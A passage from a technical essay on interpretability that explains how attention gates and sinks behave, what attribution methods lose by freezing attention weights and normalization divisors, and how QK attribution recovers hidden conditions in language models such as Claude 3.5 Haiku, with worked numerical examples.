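| Learned constant, the same for every input | 0.34 | 36.4% |
| One per entry, but always above 0.5 | 0.65 | 45.1% |

The sink almost disappears only when each head has its own gate, the gate depends on the position being updated, and the gate can nearly close. An off switch would need all three properties. The last row is particularly informative because its gate differs from the best one mainly in that it can't close.

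*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports the same pattern in 7-billion-parameter models trained from scratch. Its measure of sink frequency fell from 46.0 to 4.5 percent with gates that depended on the current representation, but only to 42.2 percent with gates that ignored the input. Prediction quality barely changed. The paper concludes that sinks act as an implicit gate, which a model stops using when it has an explicit one.

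The fifth row of the table fits Ran-Milo's proof. A gate computed from the position being read has the same value for every position that reads it, so it can't block a token for one and pass it to another. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, found that in smaller models these gates leave the sink in place, while mechanisms controlled by the query remove it.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models provide the default in another way. As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, each head has a learned number b that enters the softmax like the score of an additional position. The model discards the share that b receives, so a head can put its weight on no token at all. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying each ordinary attention weight by

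σ(log Σ exp(sⱼ) − b)

This gate compares the combined scores with a threshold, so its condition still depends on every score. With b = 0, the gate passes 99 percent of the usual output when the scores are 4 and 3, but only 6 percent when they are −3 and −4. The head can now distinguish two good matches from two poor ones, which it can't do with ordinary softmax.

### Comparison with ReLU and with a branch

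Softmax is closer to a branch than ReLU because one position can gain weight only if others lose it. A single attention head with a sink also has an `else`, whereas building an `else` from ReLUs takes two coordinated neurons.

An attention head computes its condition in the QK circuit and its data in the OV circuit, whereas a ReLU uses the same input for both. At a low temperature, the head's output therefore jumps when one position's score overtakes another's as the highest, by the difference between the two positions' values.

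But competition doesn't always produce a single winner. In the trigger task, with the trigger at position 8, the ideal solution gives seven tokens about a seventh of the weight each. The head makes a nearly two-valued choice between the first token and the rest, but it averages the rest. A head can also output a value that no position supplied. With equal weights on 5 and −5 it outputs 0, while a branch would output either 5 or −5. Softmax therefore passes two of the four tests for calling a gate a branch, those on two-valued response and exclusive alternatives, only for some heads and some texts.

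Like every gate in a dense network, softmax fails the test on skipped work, because the network also computes the values at losing positions. With softmax this extra work can be useful, since a position that loses for one query may win for a later one. In the example with scores of 10 and 0, the derivative reveals almost nothing about the alternative, but an analyst can read the losing value of −5 from the same run.

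## What do attribution methods drop when they hold a gate fixed?

An attribution method can pass credit back through a gate by holding the gate constant, differentiating it, averaging its derivative over a path of inputs, or splitting the credit by a fixed rule. Holding the gate constant drops the gate term, which is the effect of changes in how much the gate lets through. Differentiating the gate keeps this term, but the term is almost zero when the gate is saturated, so the two methods can give almost the same result.

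### One attention head, three answers

Suppose an attention head reads from two positions. Their values are 1 and 0, and their scores are 2 and 0. The first position gets 0.881 of the weight, so the output is 0.881. An edit to the text then lowers the first score to −2 without changing either value.

If the attention weights are frozen, the predicted change is zero, because neither value changed. The gradient of the output with respect to the first score is 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105, and multiplying it by the score's change of −4 gives a predicted drop of 0.42. The output actually falls by 0.76, to 0.119, because the two weights swap.

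Now suppose the first score falls from 8 to −8. The slope at 8 is only about 0.0003, so the gradient predicts a drop of about 0.005, but the output falls from almost 1 to almost 0.

| Calculation | First score falls from 2 to −2 | First score falls from 8 to −8 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights frozen | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the starting point | −0.42 | −0.005 |
| True change | −0.76 | −0.999 |

A method that freezes a gate drops the gate's term by choice, because it treats the gate as a constant. When a gate is saturated, its derivative is close to zero, so the term nearly vanishes from the gradient too. Switching from frozen weights to the gradient therefore recovers much of the term when the gate is unsaturated, but almost none of it when the gate is saturated.

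The gradient can also overestimate. If both scores start at 0, the output is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25. At that slope, lowering the first score by 4 would reduce the output by 1, making it negative, but the actual drop is 0.48.

### Saturation in a working model

The gradient calculation in the example is a small case of attribution patching, which approximates activation patching. Activation patching measures how the output changes when a researcher swaps in one activation from another prompt. It needs a separate run for every activation, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model.

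Nanda's *Attribution Patching* replaces each of these runs with the difference between the two activations times the gradient. Two forward passes and one backward pass are then enough for every activation in the model. Nanda found the approximation decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as a whole residual stream.

Kramár and colleagues compared these estimates with actual patching in Pythia-12B, an open language model. Many components that mattered received low estimates, especially keys and queries, which affect the output only through the attention scores. Patching many of these missed keys and queries changed the attention weights a lot, which suggests saturation. When only one key changes, softmax reduces to the logistic curve in the example above, and a straight line fits that curve badly if either end of the change lies on a flat part.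 Recomputing the softmax for each patched key or query removed many of these errors.

The gate term also vanishes when the positions that share a head's weight have the same value, because a position's score affects the head's output only if its value differs from that output. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a head that divides its attention equally between two positions with the same value and ignores a third with a different value. If one of the two high scores falls, the weight shifts to the other position, so the output barely changes.

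For example, with values of 1, 1 and 0 and scores of 5, 5 and 0, lowering one high score to −5 reduces the output by 0.003, because the other compensates. Lowering both reduces it by 0.98. The gradient estimates the effect of changing one score fairly well, but it predicts a drop of only 0.03 when both change. Ablating the scores one at a time would also miss this joint effect. Edin and colleagues found that this kind of compensation is common in language models.

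### Averaging over a path

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates saturation with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that uses the gradient at that point gives x an attribution of zero, even though x is the only input.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline input, such as a black image. The method averages the gradient for each input along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies that average by the change in that input. In this function, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5 and x changes by 2, so x gets the full credit of 1. In general, the credits add up to the difference between the outputs at the actual input and at the baseline.

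This calculation gives the true change in both columns when applied directly to the first score in the attention example. On the path from 8 to −8, about 76 percent of the change occurs in the middle quarter, between 2 and −2, and a gradient taken at either end misses it. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes this as the usual argument for the method, which captures regions where the output changes substantially even if the output is flat around the input.

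The average recovers a gate's influence only if the path crosses the region where the gate responds. Another example, which Sundararajan and colleagues use to compare ways of sharing credit, shows this. The function min(x₁, x₂) is a branch that selects the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), x₁ is smaller at every point on the straight path after the start, so x₁ gets all the credit and x₂ gets none. But x₂ is part of the condition, and lowering it from 3 to 0.5 would halve the output.

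In a language model, the path usually starts from a baseline for the input tokens rather than from a chosen attention score. Values, scores and normalization divisors then change together, and each token receives one number that combines what it passed on with its effect on the gates. The method is also slower than computing a single gradient, since Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input.

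### What each method does with each gate

Few methods treat every gate in a transformer alike:

| Method | Attention weights | Normalization divisor | MLP nonlinearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | constant | constant or ignored | starts from the MLP's output |
| Gradient times input | differentiated | differentiated | differentiated |
| Integrated gradients | averaged over a path | averaged over a path | averaged over a path |
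| TransformerLRP, also called CP-LRP | constant | constant | differentiated |
| AttnLRP | credit split by rule, then softmax differentiated | constant | gate constant |
| Transcoder attribution graphs | constant | constant | replaced by feature thresholds |

Direct logit attribution is the simplest of these. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token, and the method divides it among the components that wrote to the final residual stream. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) also splits each head's contribution by the position it came from. It uses the attention weights as known multipliers and gives no credit to whatever determined them. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) makes the same split and ignores layer normalization. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) divides every contribution by the final normalization's divisor, so they add up exactly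 to the difference between two answers' logits.

This exact sum covers only the last step. In the circuit described in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, some heads collect the labels given in the prompt, and other heads in the last six layers copy what they collected into the answer. Direct attribution credits the copying heads because they wrote last, so the paper has to trace the earlier transfers between heads separately.

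TransformerLRP attributes predictions back to the input. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) call attention weights "gating terms" and treat them as constants during the backward pass, so queries receive zero credit. They also treat the normalization divisor as a constant. Everywhere else, the method is ordinary gradient times input. Arras and colleagues point out that the early implementations had no propagation rule for the MLP's activation function.

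*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) applies the half rule to attention weights and values, then passes the weight's half back through softmax to the scores, using the slope of softmax at the current input. With values of 1 and 0 and scores of 2 and 0, the output is 0.881, of which the first value gets 0.44 and the first score gets 0.105. The remaining 0.335 goes to a constant term, which Achtibat and colleagues justify by noting that softmax gives every position an equal share even when all the scores are zero.

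AttnLRP gives credit to the scores that set the gate, but it relies on the same slope as the gradient, so that credit nearly vanishes when the gate saturates. With scores of 8 and 0, for example, the first score's credit falls to about 0.001. For an MLP's activation function, AttnLRP passes all the credit from output to input, which amounts to holding the gate in GELU or SiLU fixed.

### The normalization divisor

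Normalization cancels the effect of a component that changes only the length of the residual stream. An attribution method that freezes the divisor misses this cancellation, even though it divides every component's contribution by the same number.

Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4), normalization divides it by its length, 5, and the logit is the first entry of the result, 0.6. Two components each added (1.5, 2) to the stream. With the divisor frozen at 5, each gets a credit of 0.3. But removing either one while keeping the other doesn't change the logit, because the stream becomes (1.5, 2), its length becomes 2.5, and 1.5/2.5 is still 0.6.

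Differentiating the divisor gets this right but creates a different problem. Gradient times input gives each component zero credit, so the credits add up to 0 even though the logit is 0.6. Ali and colleagues prove that something similar happens in every LayerNorm, which subtracts the average before normalizing. Only a fraction ε / (ε + variance) of the incoming credit gets through, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With the typical values that Achtibat and colleagues give, an ε of one millionth and a variance of 1, that fraction is about one millionth. This is a strong practical reason to freeze the divisor, because a method that passed credit back through many such layers would have almost no credit left to distribute.

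Freezing can still cause considerable error. *READ* (2026), which attributes the outputs of a video model, compares the direction that the classifier reads with the direction to which the logit is sensitive. The two differ by the component along the residual stream, which made up 32 to 44 percent of the classifier's direction. *READ* also averages the gradient over each block's own contribution rather than taking a single gradient at the end, because the median block of the network moves the stream by about 24 percent of its length and the first block by 97 percent.

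### Why researchers freeze gates anyway

Once the gates are constants, the rest of the calculation is linear. Each contribution is a fixed multiplier times a quantity, and the contributions add up exactly. Nanda stresses that this is useful because an analyst can break a layer's effect into heads, or a head's effect into positions, and the parts will sum to the whole. In attribution patching, which uses a gradient to make the model linear, contributions add up this way only for parts of the same layer, because later activations depend on earlier ones.

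Gradient times input can overcount in an attention head, as it does in a gated neuron. With scores of 2 and 0, it credits the first value with the head's entire output of 0.881. If the score is the product of a query and a key, each gets another 0.21, which brings the total to 1.30. Ali and colleagues show that the error depends on how strongly scores and values vary together, so some heads receive too much credit and others too little. Holding the attention weights fixed restores the correct total of 0.881.

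Dividing the credit by rule also restores the total, but the shares can depend on how the formula is written. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) multiplies 2, 3 and 4 and applies the rule of equal shares at each multiplication. If 2 and 3 are multiplied first, the credits are 6, 6 and 12. If 3 and 4 are multiplied first, they are 12, 6 and 6. The product is 24 either way, and setting any of the three numbers to zero removes all of it.

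Holding the gate fixed removes the need to choose a baseline or a sharing rule. The method then measures what each position passed on for this input, which here is 0.881 from the first position and nothing from the second. Data-flow trackers provide the same kind of information about programs, and it may be the right information for someone tracing where a copied name came from. But the credits add up to 0.881 however the head arrived at its weights, so the exact total is not evidence that the explanation is complete.

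In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) defend freezing attention patterns as a way to first explain what the model does given those patterns, and then explain why it attends where it does. This is reasonable as long as someone also explains the attention patterns.

### Moving the MLP's gate into a feature

MLP layers are harder to make linear because each layer has thousands of neurons, each with its own gate. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that an interpretable feature is typically a combination of very many neurons. An analyst tracing one feature's effect on another through an MLP would have to account for the gates of all those neurons.

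A transcoder replaces the layer with a wider one in which few units are active at a time. Each unit, or feature, computes a weighted sum of the residual stream and writes its own direction to the output if the sum exceeds a threshold. The steps before and after the threshold are linear. The many gates between two features become one gate inside the receiving feature.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained such transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To build an attribution graph for a prompt, they

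1. run the original model and record its attention patterns and normalization divisors,
2. replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features and hold the recorded patterns and divisors constant,
3. add a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, so that every activation matches the original,
4. draw an edge from each active feature to each later one it affects, with a strength equal to the first feature's activation times the combined weight of all linear routes between them, and
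5. prune the graph, typically to a tenth of its nodes, at a cost of about 20 percent of the behaviour explained.

The routes in step 4 run through the residual stream and attention heads, whose frozen weights act as multipliers. Tokens and corrections also have outgoing edges. With these included, a feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its total before the threshold.

For example, suppose a feature has a threshold of 1 and incoming edges of 0.8, 0.7 and −0.2. Its total is 1.3, so it is active and outputs 1.3. If we remove the source of the 0.7 edge, the total falls to 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the feature switches off and its output falls by 1.3 rather than 0.7. The edges fully account for the total, but the threshold can make the output fall by more than the value of the removed edge. Unlike a frozen attention weight, this gate remains visible, because an analyst can compare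 the total with the threshold.

The corrections in step 3 are constants with no incoming edges, so whatever they contain remains unexplained. They can be large. Without corrections, and with attention running normally, the best substitute for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts on which the original model was very confident. Matching the original activations on one prompt also doesn't show that the transcoder computes them in the same way. To test that, the researchers had to change something and see whether both models responded alike.

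### How well the frozen model predicts interventions

In one test, Ameisen and colleagues used the graphs for 20 prompts to estimate how strongly each feature influenced each later one, including through indirect routes. They then ablated each feature in turn in the original model and measured how much the later features changed. The estimates and the measured changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the influences in the same order. This makes the graphs a fairly good guide to which features matter most to which others.

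Part of this agreement was nearly guaranteed. Ameisen and colleagues explain that a direct edge records a linear effect along fixed weights, so intervening on the first feature while attention is frozen will almost always confirm the edge. The test is more informative about indirect effects, where one feature changes a second, which then changes a third.

In another test, the team made the same small change to the frozen model and the original, such as altering an early feature or adding a random direction to the residual stream, and compared how the change spread. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalized squared error of about 0.4 (0 means a perfect match).

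The errors then compounded from layer to layer. The direction of the response got worse gradually, while its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization divisors are the cause. In the original model, a change that lengthens the residual stream also raises the divisor, which scales down the next layer's input. A frozen divisor doesn't rise, so the change may keep growing. The researchers haven't isolated this cause, and the transcoder's own errors also build up.

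None of these figures measures how much is lost by freezing attention. When Ameisen and colleagues intervened on the original model, they also held its attention patterns at their original values, so a change could not redirect attention in either model. A feature that works entirely by moving attention from one position to another would have no effect in either the graph or the test, so the two would agree. The researchers did find prompts, including multiple-choice questions, where fixed attention patterns made the graphs "essentially useless".

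## What did frozen attention patterns hide in language models?

An attribution graph with frozen attention patterns shows what the attention heads copied but not why they copied it. Ameisen and colleagues found their graphs "essentially useless" for some prompts, and they describe two of these in detail for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They chose prompts for their main case studies where attention was not central, so we can't infer from the success of those studies how often the method fails.

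### Two graphs without their conditions

One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and breaks off at "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues it with "Sally". In the graph, features on the earlier "Sally" have direct edges to features that promote "Sally" as the next word, and to the logit for "Sally". According to the graph, then, the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" had occurred. But "visiting" and "sad" had occurred too. "Sally" stands out because it came after "Aunt", and the text has just reached "Aunt" again. A program for this might be:

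```
if the word before position j matches the current word:
    predict the word at position j
```

The graph shows the second line but omits the test. Researchers call this behaviour induction, and they had already explained how attention heads produce it in small attention-only models. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method might be a step backward in this case.

The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the token "B" and to a feature that responds to text following "(b)". It doesn't show why Haiku chose "B" over "A" or "C", which are also in the prompt and followed by years, because it omits the condition that 1945 is correct. Ameisen and colleagues found by hand three features that seem to respond to the correct option in multiple-choice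 questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. The researchers suspected that the features affect where heads attend, an effect the graph leaves out.

The three labels resemble the fixed replies in the login code that King and colleagues checked, where the information lay in the choice of reply. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues make the same point in *Progress on Attention* about multiple-choice questions, where the model must choose an answer to attend to and "all of the interesting logic is involved in this choice".

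A graph can also omit part of a condition while looking fairly complete. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", Haiku finishes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows clear paths to this answer from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" matters mainly through its effect on attention patterns. An analyst who relied only on the graph would conclude that the word hardly mattered.

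### Tracing a score back to pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing conditions to the graphs. Their method depends on the form of the attention score before softmax:

score = x_q · W_QK x_k

Here x_q is the residual stream at the query position (the position the head is updating), x_k is the residual stream at the key position (a position the head can read), and W_QK is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in either vector when the other is held fixed. If both vectors are sums, the score can therefore be multiplied out like (a + b)(c + d).

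The calculation, which Kamath and colleagues call QK attribution, has three steps:

1. Use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few active features, to split both vectors into features, a constant and an error.
2. Multiply out the score, which gives one term for every pairing of a query-side part with a key-side part.
3. Sort the terms by size and inspect the largest.

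Suppose the query position has two active features and the key position has two, with the activations in brackets:

| | "name of an aunt or uncle" (3) | "first name" (2) |
|---|---|---|
| "an aunt's name comes next" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 2 × 0.25 = 1 |
| "sadness" (1) | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 2 × 0 = 0 |

The last number in each product measures how strongly the head's weights connect the two features. The products add up to a score of 4, and removing "name of an aunt or uncle" lowers it to 1. If the only other position scores 2, the head's attention to this position drops from 88 percent to 27 percent.

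An explained score is useful only if the analyst knows which heads to look at. An edge in the original graphs can combine many chains of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between the two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features from sparse autoencoders at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then passes through at most one attention layer, and its attention part is a plain sum over that layer's heads. Each head's share of the sum is its head loading:

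loading = source activation × target activation × OV connection × attention weight

The OV connection measures how strongly a head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. The loadings show which heads carried an edge, and QK attribution then explains those heads' attention scores.

Because this design has no transcoders, features affect one another through the MLPs themselves, so edges that pass through an MLP are no longer linear and may describe only the current prompt. Kamath and colleagues accepted this drawback because the two alternatives they tried, which used learned features for the attention layers, accumulated so much error that the error terms dominated the attributions.

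### What the heads were matching

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the prediction. Their attention scores combined two tests, one for any name and one for names of aunts and uncles. These tests are looser than the one in the program above, which required the preceding word to match.

To check this, Kamath and colleagues took the heads with high loadings, between 3 and 10 percent of all heads, and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" from the calculation of their attention scores. They left unchanged what the heads would copy from "Sally" if they attended to it. Haiku switched from predicting "Sally" to predicting generic aunt names. This intervention acts only through the gate term of the derivative, so a tracer with frozen attention would predict no effect.

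The intervention had to alter many heads, possibly because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they got the same effect by altering fewer than half as many heads. Freezing attention can therefore make a few heads seem more important than they are when the model runs normally.

Another group of heads labels "Sally" as an aunt's name earlier, when the model processes that word. A query-side feature for first names matches a key-side feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and the heads copy the information that the previous word was "Aunt". The complete condition therefore depends on two groups of heads, one that adds the label and one that tests for it.

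A single attention score can be the sum of several matches between query and key features. After a text about "Aunt Mary Sue", Haiku completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Query-side features for "Mary" match key-side features for "the token after 'Mary'", and features for names of aunts and uncles match each other. Each match contributes to the score independently, and there are weaker contributions too, including a general preference for names. Reporting only the largest feature pair would therefore give just one of several reasons for the score.

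For the World War II question, the heads' scores came from key-side "correct answer" features. These features raised the score even with the constant part of the query, so the heads tend to attend to correct answers in general. They raised it further when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and adding them to the tokens of A or C, and the model's answer changed accordingly. The graph now contains the condition "this option is correct", but doesn't fully show how the model computed it. The "correct answer" features appear to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for the question, and errors in the feature decomposition hide the earlier steps.

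The method also helped with an example that Anthropic's researchers had only partly explained. When Haiku is asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), it answers "grand" (big). The original graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features but didn't explain the reversal. The new analysis traced these edges to a limited group of heads whose scores depend on query-side features for "opposite". When the researchers inhibited those features, the model began to predict "petit" or its synonyms. Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a weaker effect.

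Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, studied a similar prompt, "The opposite of 'large' is", in GPT-2. Accounting for 80 percent of the edge from "large" to "small" took more than 40 heads in the ordinary model, but five in a version they trained with on/off gates that close most attention connections. The keys of those five heads depended on features for both "opposite" and "large". So "opposite" helps determine where heads attend in both GPT-2 and Haiku, although it acted on the key side in GPT-2, while Kamath and colleagues inhibited it on the query side in Haiku.

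### Different heads for "yes" and "no"

The clearest case of a branch hidden by tracing only values is a question about bananas. Asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Haiku answers "Yes". With "red" in place of "yellow", it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did. They traced each answer backwards instead:

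| | "yellow" | "red" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Yes | No |
| Feature behind the answer | "correct answer" | "false statements about equalities" |
| Feature behind that | "plausible properties of things" | "discordant statements" |
| Main source of its input | features on "banana" | features on "banana" |
| Heads that carried it | concordance heads | discordance heads |

The features on "banana" were mostly generic noun features, along with some specific to bananas. The ones that mattered most differed somewhat between the two prompts, but this didn't explain why one set led to "plausible" and the other to "discordant". The outputs differed because concordance heads turn information about the noun into "plausible properties", while discordance heads turn it into "discordant statements".

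The colour determines which group attends to "banana". A pairing of "yellow" on the query side with "banana" on the key side raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores. A pairing of "red" with "banana" does the reverse. As a program, this would be:

```
if the colour fits the noun:
    write "plausible"
else:
    write "discordant"
```

Each position in a language model of this kind can attend only to itself and earlier positions. "Banana" comes before the colour, so the model computes the same vectors there in both prompts, and the heads have the same values to copy. On this route, the colour affects the answer only by changing the attention weights. The two values correspond to the constants true and false in the branch on H at the start of this subject, and the colour corresponds to H. If an analyst froze the attention weights from the "yellow" prompt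 and changed the colour to "red", the concordance heads would still write "plausible".

Kamath and colleagues tested the condition by adding one "red" feature to the query-side input of these heads in the "yellow" prompt and subtracting one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either type could also flip the answer.

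The two outcomes exclude each other because the two groups of heads respond to the same pairings with opposite signs. This exclusion doesn't come from softmax, which only makes positions compete within a single head. The arrangement is more like the pair of ReLU neurons that together make an `if` with an `else`. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. The researchers suggest that several concordance heads may each check one aspect of a statement, with a "Yes" requiring a match on all of them, while a strong signal from one discordance head is enough for a "No".

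The same heads seem to check sums. Haiku accepts 18 + 5 = 23 and rejects 18 + 6 = 23. The query side had a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5, and the key side had a feature for "5" or "6". Again, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model computed the sum and then compared it with 23. They call their conclusions about these heads preliminary and don't yet know how many kinds of properties the heads can check.

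Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, had found similar heads in four small open models. Each prompt showed a sum with its result, then repeated the result in a final answer, such as a number of apples. "Consistency heads" attended strongly from the final answer to the earlier result when the digits matched, and other heads attended strongly when they didn't.

An analyst who knows this condition can predict a failure. If a prompt gives 5 + 8 = 16 and then concludes that Jane has 16 apples, the digits match, so the model should accept the mistake. All four models had great difficulty with such prompts, although they could compute the sums correctly. Qwen-2.5-1.5B's average accuracy was about 12 percent. Bertolazzi and colleagues then replaced the activations of six consistency heads with activations from a prompt where the two numbers disagreed. This was enough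 to control whether Qwen-2.5-1.5B detected the error. But it changes a head's output as well as where it attends, so it isolates the gate less cleanly than the banana experiment. The check is also simpler, because comparing two numbers in the text requires no knowledge about bananas.

### From scores to attention weights

QK attribution explains a head's attention scores, but the head's output depends on its attention weights, and each weight depends on the scores at every position. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it didn't attend to the others. Their method calculates the terms for every position, including negative terms, but an analyst has to search them by hand for the important inhibitory effects.

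Even the largest term in a score may have no effect on the attention weights. When the score is multiplied out, each query-side feature is also paired with the constant part of the key. The resulting term is the same at every position, so softmax cancels it. In the table of aunts and names, the same thing happens if the other position also contains "name of an aunt or uncle" at the same strength. Removing the feature from both positions lowers both scores by 3 and leaves the weights unchanged.

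Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, start from a head's attention to a particular position. Their method, ACC, looks for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest set of directions they wrote in, without which the head would not have attended there. The candidate directions come from the singular value decomposition of the head's QK weights, which splits the weights into pairs of one query-side and one key-side direction. A head usually relies on only a few of these pairs when it attends to a given position.

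ACC accounts for competing positions with a linear substitute for softmax. The poster for the work, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines "relative attention" as a position's score minus the average score of the other positions. This makes it easy to divide credit among components, but an average can hide one strong competitor. In the earlier example, where one position scores 5 and ten others score 0, the first position's relative attention is 5 and its weight is 94 percent. If one competitor's score rises to 5, the first position's relative attention falls only to 4.5, but its weight falls to 49 percent.

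A later version of the method uses the actual softmax weight. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, call it ACC++. For each head and pair of positions, ACC++

1. splits the residual stream into the outputs of earlier components,
2. splits each output along the head's singular directions, so that every candidate signal is one component writing in one direction,
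3. ranks the signals by their effect on the attention weight, using integrated gradients, and
4. removes the highest-ranked signals one at a time, recomputing softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

The signals removed in step 4 become edges in the graph, and the method repeats the process for the heads that produced them. It counts a signal only if the signal raises the chosen position's score relative to those of competing positions, so it ignores any term that raises every score equally.

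The resulting graphs are much smaller. In one standard task, the model should complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to a store, and John gave a bottle to" with "Mary". The average graph for this task shrank from 7,086 edges with ACC to 215 with ACC++ in Gemma-2 2B, and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 Small. Franco and colleagues conclude that many of ACC's edges were unnecessary for the attention decisions it traced.

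They also found that one head can do the same job in response to different cues. In GPT-2 Small, a head in a late layer copies the correct name to the output whether that name comes first or second of the two. When it comes second, earlier heads mark it as the "second item in a parallel pair", and the copying head uses that mark to find it. When it comes first, the copying head relies on more general cues about repeated or parallel structure. Direct logit attribution would credit the same head with copying the name in both cases, but it would not show that the head used different cues to select it.

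The descriptions of the signals are less reliable than the signals themselves. A language model wrote them, and a language model also checked whether they fitted texts that activate the signal better than random texts. By this fairly lenient standard, 63 percent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small but only 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ also can't trace causes through MLP layers. It can identify an MLP as the source of a signal that steered a head, but not what caused the MLP to produce that signal. The threshold in step 4 is a rule of thumb.

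Other researchers split up attention scores differently. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for small groups of directions in which matching queries and keys produce high scores. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the query and key weights into parts that can extend over several heads. One pair of these parts helps more than one head attend to recent tokens, so examining heads one by one could miss part of a condition.

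Many circuit-tracing studies still don't explain attention at all. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, both freeze attention patterns.

### The same heads on other texts

The condition that explains a head's behavior on one prompt may be a special case of a more general one. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for examining heads over a broad range of texts and used it on the Haiku head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated the head most strongly were multiple-choice questions. It also responded to sentiment classification and to dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the head seemed to attend to content that the model had marked as relevant and copy it. Testing for the correct option was one case of a more general test, which Luger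 and colleagues say they can't yet describe precisely enough to check.

Another head extends induction to rhyme. At the end of the word "gleam" in a poem, it attends to the line break after "dream". It does this by matching a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as in ordinary induction, so rhyme affects only where the head attends. As in the "Sally" example, an analyst who traced only values would conclude that the model predicted a line break because there had been one before.

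The attended word can be almost irrelevant to the condition. Luger and colleagues found a head that tends to attend to the odd one out. They used 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, though one was not. The head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others 98 percent of the time.

In an ordinary text about a trip to Zambia, however, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written features for Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. They could explain this behavior only by tracing the key-side features back to the earlier head. Many other examples of the later head's attention remain unexplained.

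Explaining individual examples doesn't necessarily reveal the rule behind them. Haiku splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and one early head attends from the second piece to the first. Luger and colleagues tried the years one by one and found that the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The QK attributions don't show this limit. They are easy to read, pairing a feature for "1" with a feature for the last three digits, and they suggest that the head does this for every year from 1000 to 1999.

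HeadVis also examines one pair of positions at a time, so it doesn't explain how positions compete for attention. A head could implement "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by giving A a higher score than B. In a text without A, the pairs of features behind B's score would explain why B is a good match, but they wouldn't show that A would have scored higher. Luger and colleagues say their analysis would miss such logic, and they don't know how often heads use it.

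## Can attribution explain a path that was not taken?

A program can reveal a condition by leaving a variable alone. Suppose a building's control system runs these three lines:

```
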